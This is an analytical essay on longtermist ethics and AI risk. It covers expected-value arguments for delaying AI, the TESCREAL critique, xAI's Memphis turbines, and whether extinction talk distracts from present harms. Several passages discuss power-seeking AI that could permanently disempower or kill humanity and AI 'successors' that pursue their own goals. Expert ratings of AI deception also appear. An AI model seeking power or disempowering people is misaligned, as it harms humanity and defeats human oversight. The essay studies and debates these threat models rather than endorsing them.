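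The long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of a housing policy, because extinction is permanent. It is much harder to predict how long humanity would last if it survived. Suppose we prevent an extinction, but every year there is some chance that a later event, perhaps another catastrophe, will cancel the benefit. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, the benefit lasts 1,000 years on average. With ten billion lives per century, this comes to 100 billion future lives, about twelve times the number of people alive today. To reach 100 trillion lives, the yearly chance would have to be one in a million.

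Bostrom's figure of ten million years of delay therefore depends on humanity becoming very safe. If humanity instead faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it could expect to survive four more centuries. Halving the risk in this century alone would raise that to four and a half. If the risk were 1 per cent per century, halving it for this century would also add half a century. In general, if the risk is otherwise constant, eliminating a given fraction of this century's risk adds only that fraction of a century, however large the risk is. Anyone who multiplies the reduction by a billion years of possible lives is counting people who would probably never be born, because a later catastrophe would happen first.

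The gain is much larger if we live in what some writers call a "time of perils", with high risk now and low risk later. If surviving this century would give humanity another 10,000 centuries, reducing this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent would add an expected 1,000 centuries. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that we may be advanced enough to face great danger but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on protection. They add that speeding up growth might be the best way to get through this period sooner, so assuming a time of perils does not always support delay.

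We don't know whether the risk will fall. Even a 1 per cent chance that it falls to one in a million per year adds a trillion future lives to the expected total, ten times the 100 billion expected at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. Uncertainty about how long our influence will last therefore strengthens the longtermist case, but also makes it depend on an unlikely, very good future.

Greaves and MacAskill regard this dependence on small probabilities as one of the most serious problems for their view. They imagine a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a million trillion people. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many people on average, but it almost certainly saves nobody. Many people think it is permissible to save the 1,000.

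Finding a principle that permits this is surprisingly difficult. Suppose we start with the certain rescue and repeatedly accept a chance 1 per cent smaller than the last in return for saving ten times as many people. Each trade seems reasonable, but after about 2,750 of them we have only a one in a trillion chance of saving anyone. To avoid this result, we would have to refuse at some point to save ten times as many people at a slightly smaller chance, and philosophers have not agreed on where that point is.

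AI safety may not require such extreme gambles. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending $1 billion on it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people wear helmets and seat belts to avoid smaller risks. The gamble is more extreme for a donor who gives $10,000, which changes the odds by perhaps one in ten billion. Society also faces an extreme gamble if most of the value comes from an unlikely future that lasts for millions of years.

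We might also be wrong about what would help. Medieval Christians who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread their faith by force, because they did not foresee what science would do. Greaves and MacAskill admit that we could be overlooking something equally important, but they think it is too pessimistic to say that AI safety research is as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer. Their argument is a good defence of safety research but a weaker defence of delaying AI, because a badly designed pause could make AI more dangerous.

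In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions the risk estimates. Many warnings about AI assume that systems with very different goals will all seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it by any means available. He would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. To expect a catastrophe, we need a reason to think that AI systems will care so little about people that they would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that neither the examples of badly trained systems nor the best-known mathematical results provide one.

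One of Thorstad's examples is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but a more powerful system might still act on one. Thorstad has shown that some influential arguments are incomplete, but he hasn't shown that the danger is negligible.

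Thorstad suggests that such doubts make work on poverty and global health relatively more attractive. These doubts matter most to someone who counts only the living. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were ten times lower than Greaves and MacAskill assume, and money still prevented the same fraction of it, the cost of saving a present person would rise from $12,000 to $120,000, which is 30 times the cost of saving someone with mosquito nets. If 100 trillion future lives are counted, $100 spent on AI safety would still save ten people in expectation.

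### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

Some advocates of faster development also argue that extinction caused by AI would differ greatly from extinction caused by an asteroid. An asteroid might leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but the AI systems that killed us would presumably survive and could build a civilisation of their own. The deaths of eight billion people would be a terrible loss, but the vast future described in "Astronomical Waste" could still happen. On this argument, we should weigh those deaths against the lives that AI might save, much as someone who counts only present people would.

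This argument is a problem for any calculation that treats human extinction caused by AI as the loss of every future life. But a galaxy full of AI systems could still mean a permanent loss of humanity's prospects if their civilisation were worth much less than ours could have been. The AI systems might not be conscious, in which case nothing would be good or bad for them. Or they might be conscious but miserable, or spend billions of years on some pointless goal.

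Defenders of replacement can answer that nobody has shown why only biological brains could be conscious. Greaves and MacAskill agree that computers could probably support conscious minds, but they see this as a reason to care more about which AI systems take over. If a superintelligence populated the galaxy with other minds, its goals could determine whether trillions of them lived well or badly. The future could be enormous either way, and what we do now might affect its quality rather than its size.

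The replacement argument would make future lives irrelevant only if we expected the successors' civilisation to be almost exactly as good as ours. Suppose humanity would otherwise have 100 trillion good lives. If we expected an AI civilisation to be even 1 per cent less valuable, the loss would be equivalent to a trillion lives, over 100 times the number of people alive today. The successors might instead be wiser and happier than we are, but we would have little reason to expect that from a system that had killed eight billion people to achieve its goals.

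Advocates of speed argue more convincingly that delay may only postpone the transition. If AI systems will eventually run the world whatever we do, another ten years of human control adds very little to a future of millions of years. To justify the wait on behalf of future generations, defenders of delay must show that the extra time would produce successors with better goals or keep humans in control permanently. Safety research during the wait could improve those goals, and the benefit could last because a superintelligence might preserve whatever goals it began with. If the researchers learned nothing useful, present people would have waited ten years with almost no benefit to future generations.

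## When do promised future benefits excuse present harms?

Asking dying patients to wait for the sake of later generations is one use of a more general argument, that a large enough future good can justify harming or neglecting people now, even if that good is unlikely. In terms of expected value, a harm of size H is worth causing if p × G is greater than H, where G is the size of the later good and p is the probability that causing the harm will bring it about. Suppose a project will certainly cause 1,000 deaths and has a one in a billion chance of saving 100 trillion future lives. The expected gain is 100,000 lives, which is 100 times the loss, so the project easily meets this condition.

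Here p is how much the harmful project raises the chance of the benefit, which is easy to confuse with the chance of the benefit itself. If a cure has a 60 per cent chance of arriving with the project and a 59 per cent chance without it, p is 1 per cent. Multiplying the value of the cure by 60 per cent credits the project with a benefit that was probably coming anyway.

People who want to build AI quickly use its promised benefits to defend the harms of building it. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to help cure all diseases and calls developing it a moral obligation to our children. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI's benefits for the climate alone would far outweigh the energy it uses. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) quote him as an example of this reasoning in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

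Others appeal to future benefits to defend spending on extinction risk instead of present needs. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru recalls hearing this argument more than ten years earlier. An acquaintance told her that preventing a superintelligence from wiping out humanity was the most important thing anyone could do, even if the chance of it wanting to was minuscule, because so many people would live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous.

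### The critics' case

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think both uses come from a family of beliefs they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are hopes for enhanced humans, superhuman machines and a civilisation spread across space. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have. Torres argues in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up mostly share a vision of the future and disagree about how likely disaster is. Torres also asks what actions would be off limits in protecting that future if the goal is a paradise for trillions.

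Torres's most alarming example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has supported military strikes on data centres even at some risk of nuclear war. When asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent general AI, he said that enough should survive to rebuild the population.

Gebru and Torres also argue that trying to build general AI is already harming people. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises their paper as arguing that nobody can design proper safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Training such systems also takes a great deal of energy, and the pollution falls mostly on marginalised groups, who benefit least from the systems. Companies can then avoid accountability for these harms by presenting themselves as guardians of humanity's future.

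The paper traces these beliefs back to twentieth-century eugenics. That history may explain some attitudes among AI developers, but we can't use it to judge whether a large future benefit outweighs a present harm. The complaint about who bears the harms of AI is stronger, and it doesn't depend on where the developers' ideas came from.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan says the label lumps together people who hold very different views. People who worry about AI generally expect it within decades and think the danger is substantial, so their argument doesn't depend on one-in-a-billion chances. Few of them have done anything extreme, and effective altruists condemned the cryptocurrency fraud committed by Sam Bankman-Fried, a member of their movement. Governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, as Yudkowsky does.

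This is a good defence of how most longtermists behave, but a weaker answer to Torres's question about what they would forbid. Brennan concedes that people who refuse to follow such arguments to the end struggle to name a principled place to stop, and prefer to change the subject.

AlgorithmWatch objects to calculating whether future benefits outweigh present harms. Loi and colleagues note that we can learn a coin's odds by tossing it many times, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe are personal judgements about something that has never happened. They also deny that human dignity is a quantity that enough future happiness could outweigh. The first point doesn't justify ignoring such estimates, since any government facing a new danger has to rely on judgement. But someone who asks others to suffer for a benefit should need better evidence than someone who takes the risk alone.

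Loi and colleagues' most interesting objection is one that a longtermist could accept. Violations of human rights may weaken democracy, and weakened democracies may fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They admit that this link needs more research. If it is real, though, present harms also cause enormous expected harm to future people. In the example above, the project gained 100,000 expected lives from a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the future. If the 1,000 deaths caused enough distrust to raise the risk of extinction by one in a billion, they would cancel that gain, leaving a net loss of 1,000 lives.

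Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), ask who should make the sacrifices and who gets to decide. They write that asteroid defence clearly deserves some of the world's resources, but that giving it a quarter would be absurd. They also imagine a billionaire whose technology does harm now and might wipe out humanity later. He could persuade the public that today's harms are worth enduring by funding talk of distant dangers and exaggerated benefits. Their moral point holds whether or not such talk diverts attention, because the person who judges the sacrifice worthwhile is often the one who profits from it.

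### Small preferences that add up

Neglect can do great damage even when no single decision looks harmful. On the figures Greaves and MacAskill use in their case for strong longtermism, $100 spent on AI safety does far more expected good than $100 spent on mosquito nets. A donor who follows those figures will choose AI safety over nets every year. The philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer calls this problem the Far-Future Priority Objection.

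Suppose 1,000 donors each move $100,000 from mosquito nets to AI safety. At $4,000 per life saved, each decision means 25 fewer lives saved, for a total of 25,000. Hupfer's *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* compares this to a law that does not mention a minority but steadily moves resources from it to a better-off group nearby. After ten years the minority is much worse off, and we could reasonably say the law has seriously harmed it.

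Longtermists usually reply that they oppose doing serious harm. Hupfer thinks this reply leaves them with a dilemma. If they may never cause serious harm, and repeated neglect counts as serious harm, they must stop prioritizing the future. If they may cause it when enough is at stake, their opposition to it protects nobody, because trillions of future lives are always at stake.

The comparison with the law is inexact because a government owes all its citizens fair treatment, while a donor who has never given to a malaria charity has taken nothing from the people the charity helps. The objection is much stronger against a government that cuts an existing health programme, since people may have come to depend on it.

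Brennan answers that effective altruist funders spread their money across causes that help people now and causes that protect future people. The best opportunities in any field run out, so a sensible funder takes the easiest ones from several fields. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy have done this, but their own arithmetic doesn't really explain it. If there are 100 trillion future lives, AI safety saves about 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as mosquito nets, so its returns would have to fall to a four-thousandth of their present level before nets became the better choice. With a trillion trillion lives, they would have to fall by a factor of 40 trillion. Funders who still pay for nets probably hold some further belief, such as that people in need now have a claim that the calculation leaves out.

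### How far high stakes can override duties

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill writes that concern for the long term does not justify violating people's rights. He argues that calculations that seem to support a harmful act are almost always mistaken in practice, and that the act may be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

His and Greaves's argument for a duty to help the far future has a similar limit. As Thornley sets it out, we should choose one of the best actions if its effects are much better than those of the alternatives, the personal cost is comparatively small, and it violates no serious moral constraint. This is more modest than the Stakes Principle that Mogensen attacks, because it leaves rights in place. On Thornley's wording, high stakes can override a rich person's freedom to spend money on a yacht, but they don't permit a company to poison its neighbours.

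It is less clear that the limit would hold when the stakes are very high. The Effective Altruism Forum post *in defense of stakes sensitivity* calls the principle extremely modest, because many people who believe in moral constraints already think even the most serious ones can give way in an emergency. That is true, but it brings back Hupfer's dilemma. If a large enough disaster suspends every constraint, someone who counts trillions of future people will see such disasters everywhere.

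Ordinary emergencies have features that this reasoning leaves out. A fire crew may pull down a house to stop a fire that is about to reach a town. The danger is plain, there is no gentler way to stop the fire, and the town should pay the owner afterwards. A one in a billion chance that pulling down the house will some day save a great city would not justify doing it. An emergency exception that requires good evidence and necessity does not cover every harm that might bring a future benefit.

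The philosopher Emma Curran raises a different difficulty, about adding up small claims, in *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025). In Curran's example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, each of whom faces a one in a million chance of dying in a single AI catastrophe. The research would halve that chance, saving 50 people in expectation, so simply adding up the benefits implies that Arthur should let the ten patients die.

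Scanlon's case of Jones and the World Cup viewers persuades many people that we should not always add up claims in this way. If we compare people one at a time, each patient can complain of near-certain death, while each citizen can complain only of an extra one in two million chance of death. Some moderate views allow weaker claims to add up if they are strong enough to be relevant to the larger one. Curran tests for relevance by asking whether a person could permissibly refuse to make a sacrifice to save someone else. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across the road, and there is a very small chance that a car will kill him if he crosses. He ought to cross, so Curran concludes that tiny risks of death are not relevant to near-certain death.

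One reply is that the citizens' deaths would be real, whoever turned out to die. Curran accepts this reply when the citizens' risks are independent. Arthur could then expect about 50 people to die if he helped the ten patients, and he could point to those deaths to explain to the patients why he didn't help them. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody, so Arthur can be almost certain that if he helps the patients, nobody will die as a result.

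Heikkinen also finds a conflict between strong longtermism and limits on adding up claims, but thinks longtermists would do better to argue against those limits than to accommodate them. They could argue that the limits have an accumulation problem much like the one Hupfer finds in longtermism. Suppose the risk of catastrophe in Arthur's country were higher, and each of 20,000 donors could lower it by one in two million by funding research. If they all follow Curran's reasoning and each treats ten patients instead, they save 200,000 people. If they had all funded research, they would have cut the risk by one percentage point, which is worth a million expected lives. At that scale, each citizen's claim is no longer tiny, since Harry could probably refuse to cross a road that carried a 1 per cent chance of death.

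Curran's argument is strongest against individual donors because they can change the risk very little. It is much weaker when a single decision by a government or leading developer could change everyone's chance of survival by a percentage point or more. A change that large might justify a large sacrifice, but only if it is real and the sacrifice is needed to achieve it.

### Betting on AI to solve the climate

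Energy use is a good test because both the harm and some of the promised benefits can be estimated. At a conference in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it was not organised to meet them. He said he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI and still have the problem.

The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that the electricity used by data centres causes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. That figure covers all data centres, including those not used for AI. The agency expected emissions of about 300 million tonnes in 2035 in its main scenario, and up to 500 million if AI grew much faster. It also estimated that existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if industry, transport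 and building managers adopted them widely. On those figures, about 21 per cent of the possible savings would offset the data centres' emissions in the main scenario, and about 36 per cent would offset them in the faster one.

The savings that make Schmidt's bet look good depend on wide adoption. The agency cautioned that nothing yet under way would ensure this, and that without it the savings might be marginal. Most of the savings also don't require the growth that causes the emissions. Software that adjusts a building's heating or finds leaks in a gas network needs far less computing power than a new frontier model. A government could subsidise those tools and still require new data centres to use clean power.

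Schmidt might answer that he was thinking of a scientific breakthrough, such as cheap fusion power, which the agency's estimate of 1,400 million tonnes leaves out. Such a breakthrough could be worth far more than all the savings in the estimate. We would still need to know how much more likely it becomes, or how much sooner it arrives, if data centres burn gas. Loi and colleagues ask what happens if fusion comes too late, or if AI reduces total energy use but leaves some places short of water. Emissions also still matter after a climate target is missed, since every further tonne adds to the warming. Much of that warming will affect people born later, so future people bear part of the harm from a policy whose defenders appeal to their interests.

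### The Memphis turbines

Some pollution from power generation stays close to its source, unlike carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre called Colossus in South Memphis in 2024. The grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so the company brought in gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines on aerial photographs. None had an air permit. The centre estimated that they could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and can worsen asthma. Boxtown, a largely Black neighbourhood a few miles away, already had a long history of industrial pollution.

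Local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025, with limits on their emissions. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that temporary turbines were not exempt under a new federal rule.

The two sides also disagree about how much pollution residents have breathed. Tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but did not measure ozone, the main component of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee later told *Time* that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79 per cent since xAI arrived. Brief peaks may have little effect on yearly averages, and nobody can say which cases of asthma, if any, the turbines have made worse. Residents can still object to an added risk, as they could to a factory that might be leaking.

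Most of the gains go to people outside Memphis. xAI's owners profit if its models succeed, and its users live all over the world. Memphis gets some jobs and tax revenue, and the city decided to spend a quarter of the property tax it collects from xAI on neighbourhoods within five miles of the site. This does compensate residents, but it does not undo damage to their lungs, and nobody gave them a right to refuse.

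Even if xAI's models some day do enormous good, that alone does not excuse the pollution from its turbines. The company could have fitted pollution controls to every turbine from the start, or waited for more power from the grid. Either choice might have cost it money and delayed it by some months in its race with competitors. To excuse the pollution, xAI's defenders would have to show that getting the same models a few months earlier is worth the risk to residents, and that the company could not have paid for cleaner equipment.

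A hospital might be justified in running an old diesel generator for two days after a storm to keep its patients alive. Its neighbours would breathe worse air, but the benefit would be certain, urgent and impossible to get in any other way, and the neighbours might one day be patients there themselves.

### When caution is the alleged harm

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He called such deaths a form of murder if an AI that was kept from existing could have prevented them. On this view, it is people urging caution who harm today's patients for the sake of later safety.

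"Murder" is the wrong word, because a company that spends another year testing a system has killed nobody, and neither has a chemist who retires before discovering a drug. Andreessen has a better case against governments. If a government forbids a company to sell a working cure, officials have stopped someone else from helping patients, which goes beyond failing to help them, and the patients can demand a very good reason.

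Whether a delay leads to more deaths depends on what happens during it. Suppose a diagnostic system would save 1,000 patients a month, but a hidden fault would kill 200 a month until someone noticed it a year later. If doctors start using the system now, it saves a net 9,600 people in the first year. If a month of testing finds the fault first, the 1,000 patients the system would have saved that month die, but the repaired system saves 11,000 people in the remaining eleven months, 1,400 more than it would have saved without the delay. If the system has no fault, the month of testing leads to 1,000 more deaths.

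The size of the harm also depends on what is slowed. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation. Brennan replies that for most of history only about half of children lived to 15, compared with 96 per cent today, and that many disabled people and premature babies survive only because of modern technology. Andreessen's complaint is strong against a general halt. It is much weaker against a pause in training larger frontier models, because during the pause clinics could keep using the models they have and researchers could keep developing drugs with specialised software.

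Caution harms patients who would have lived if a cure had come sooner, and nobody can compensate them afterwards. It also benefits people who would otherwise have died in an accident, some of whom may be the same patients. A regulator who wants to delay a system therefore has to meet the standard that xAI's defenders failed to meet in Memphis. She needs evidence that the danger is serious, that the delay will reduce it, and that a less harmful precaution, such as releasing the system to a few hospitals first, would not work as well.

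## Does concern about long-term risk distract from present harms?

Supporters of caution about future AI also face criticism from people who don't want to speed up its development. Researchers who study bias, surveillance and bad working conditions complain that talk of extinction draws attention, money and legislation away from people whom AI already harms. This is mainly a factual claim, unlike the moral charge that longtermists use future goods to excuse present harm. Its truth doesn't depend on whether people who fear extinction also care about problems such as biased sentencing.

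### The reply to the pause letter

The safety researcher Krakovna (2018) wrote in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* that she often heard people in machine learning complain that concern about long-term risk distracts from present harms. The complaint became much more prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it within days.

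The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models whose authors included Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognize it. But they thought that speculation about powerful digital minds overshadowed these proposals. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

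The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), did ask whether we should automate away all jobs, and said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. The reply endorsed that last point. But the letter was about jobs that AI might eliminate later, while the reply was about workers already traumatised by filtering chatbot output. A pause in training would have done nothing for those workers. The reply called instead for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

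In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers by asking why we shouldn't care about both. This is a fair reply to the claim that only present harms matter, but it doesn't tell us whether one concern crowds out the other in practice. Critics were still making the complaint in November 2025, when, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker, head of the messaging service Signal, told a conference that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power.

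### The argument in premises

Critics have argued, mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about systems that don't exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

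For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would detract from work on present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in generative AI investment, which grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, since it could have both attracted investors and alarmed people worried about existential risk. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played down the dangers. Telling politicians that its product might kill everyone would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation.

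Companies also appear reluctant to discuss harms of any kind. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from warning officials about safety risks. As for politicians, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

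Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they concede there could be some distraction. Their examples are strong evidence that politicians have not forgotten present harms, but weaker evidence that talk of extinction hasn't reduced action on them. Nobody knows what California would have passed if its legislators had not spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, but he is hardly a neutral judge of whether the institute's campaigns do harm.

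Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggests how the distraction might work. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a warning from famous scientists could change what everyone discusses. This is plausible, but people who read about extinction might otherwise have read about football or the weather rather than AI's present harms. A story about extinction might also get someone interested in AI and lead them to read about bias.

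### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested how these narratives affect readers. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

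The researchers divided participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would react to the subject rather than the writing.

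Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how headlines about extinction changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

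| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
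| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made readers more worried about extinction, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Worry fell for only one of the seven present harms, and rose slightly or hardly moved for the rest. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

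The exception, a fall of 0.42 points, only just missed significance after the adjustment, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A range calculated from the reported figures shows that the third experiment's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least for people who have just read five headlines. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That wording describes the results better than the flat denial in the paper's title.

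Rating scales are also limited here because participants could give every risk a high score, while a newspaper editor with one front page or a minister with time for one bill has to choose. The experiments provide no direct evidence about editors, ministers, foundations or the researchers they consult. The pause letter's critics were at least as worried about what these people do as about public opinion.

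### Agendas, money and laws

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that official agendas have been distorted. They collected 167 papers on the risks of large, general-purpose AI models, nearly all published between 2018 and mid-2023, and recorded which harms each discussed. Bias appeared in 42.5 per cent of the papers, misinformation in about 27 per cent and environmental damage in about 11 per cent. Only two papers, about 1 per cent, dealt with extreme or catastrophic risks. Yet they say such risks dominated the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the G7's talks on AI. They call this mismatch a "visibility gap".

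The count probably understates academic interest in catastrophe. The researchers started from papers they already knew on algorithmic harms, including "Stochastic Parrots", then followed citations and searched databases for work on current kinds of model. Older work on superintelligence would rarely use the same terms. They also counted papers but did not measure the agendas in the same way. The number of papers about a risk doesn't measure how serious it is either, since few people were studying new coronaviruses in 2018, shortly before one caused a pandemic.

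The figures also make it hard to believe that fear of extinction had taken over research by 2023, since nearly all the papers were about something else. The complaint is more convincing when applied to the summit. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. This defence is reasonable, provided those other bodies and governments do address present harms.

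President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation also kept funding work on present harms. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) also rose, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. But two organisations are a small sample, and the grants might have risen further without the attention to extinction.

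Europe has a larger spending imbalance that has little to do with concern about extinction. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* reports that technology companies spent €113 million in one year lobbying the European Union, while one of the main funds for civil society groups working on AI spent about €2 million a year. If those groups go unheard, the companies' lobbying budgets are a likelier reason than the pause letter.

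The two sides often respond to different claims because one measures the share of attention that present harms receive and the other measures the amount. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI's dangers, 90 of them on present harms. After a famous scientist's warning, they publish 300, 180 of them on present harms. The share has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent, but the number has doubled. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues complain about shares, while Swoboda and colleagues mostly reply that the amount of attention has held up or grown. Amounts matter more when the total can grow, as it can with newspaper articles or charitable grants, but a summit with only four round tables has to drop one subject to make room for another.

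### What experts and the public put first

If concern about long-term risk had displaced concern about present harms among experts, they might rank the most futuristic dangers first and ignore the rest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. They assessed the severity only of risks they knew about.

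These five risks had the highest average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming that nobody took further precautions.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
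| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The list mixes the concerns of both camps. When the experts had to name the three risks that worried them most, they did not agree on a single priority. Dangerous capabilities, such as weapons and cyberattacks, came first, but only 27 per cent chose them. Concentration of power, one of the harms in the reply to the pause letter, was next with 24 per cent. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent.

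Hardly any of this depends on how much future generations count, since more than nine in ten of the people alive in late 2030 were already alive when the experts answered. An event also counted as a catastrophe if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable damage to something like democracy, all of which are far short of extinction. The probabilities may still be too high, because some of the experts volunteered, and people who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than forecasters with good records do. The experts weren't asked which risks were neglected, so the study can't show whether money and attention match their priorities.

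The public seems to respond much more to present harms than to long-term risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. It also reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the British summit, then rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

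The authors work for advocacy organisations and a campaign agency and want the public to demand regulation, so they are not disinterested. People may also say that a message moves them and then do nothing. But the authors are themselves worried about extinction, so the result is not what one might expect from them. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think the resulting pressure will also produce laws against larger dangers. This is almost the reverse of what the critics fear, since the authors would use present harms to draw attention to the long-term risk.

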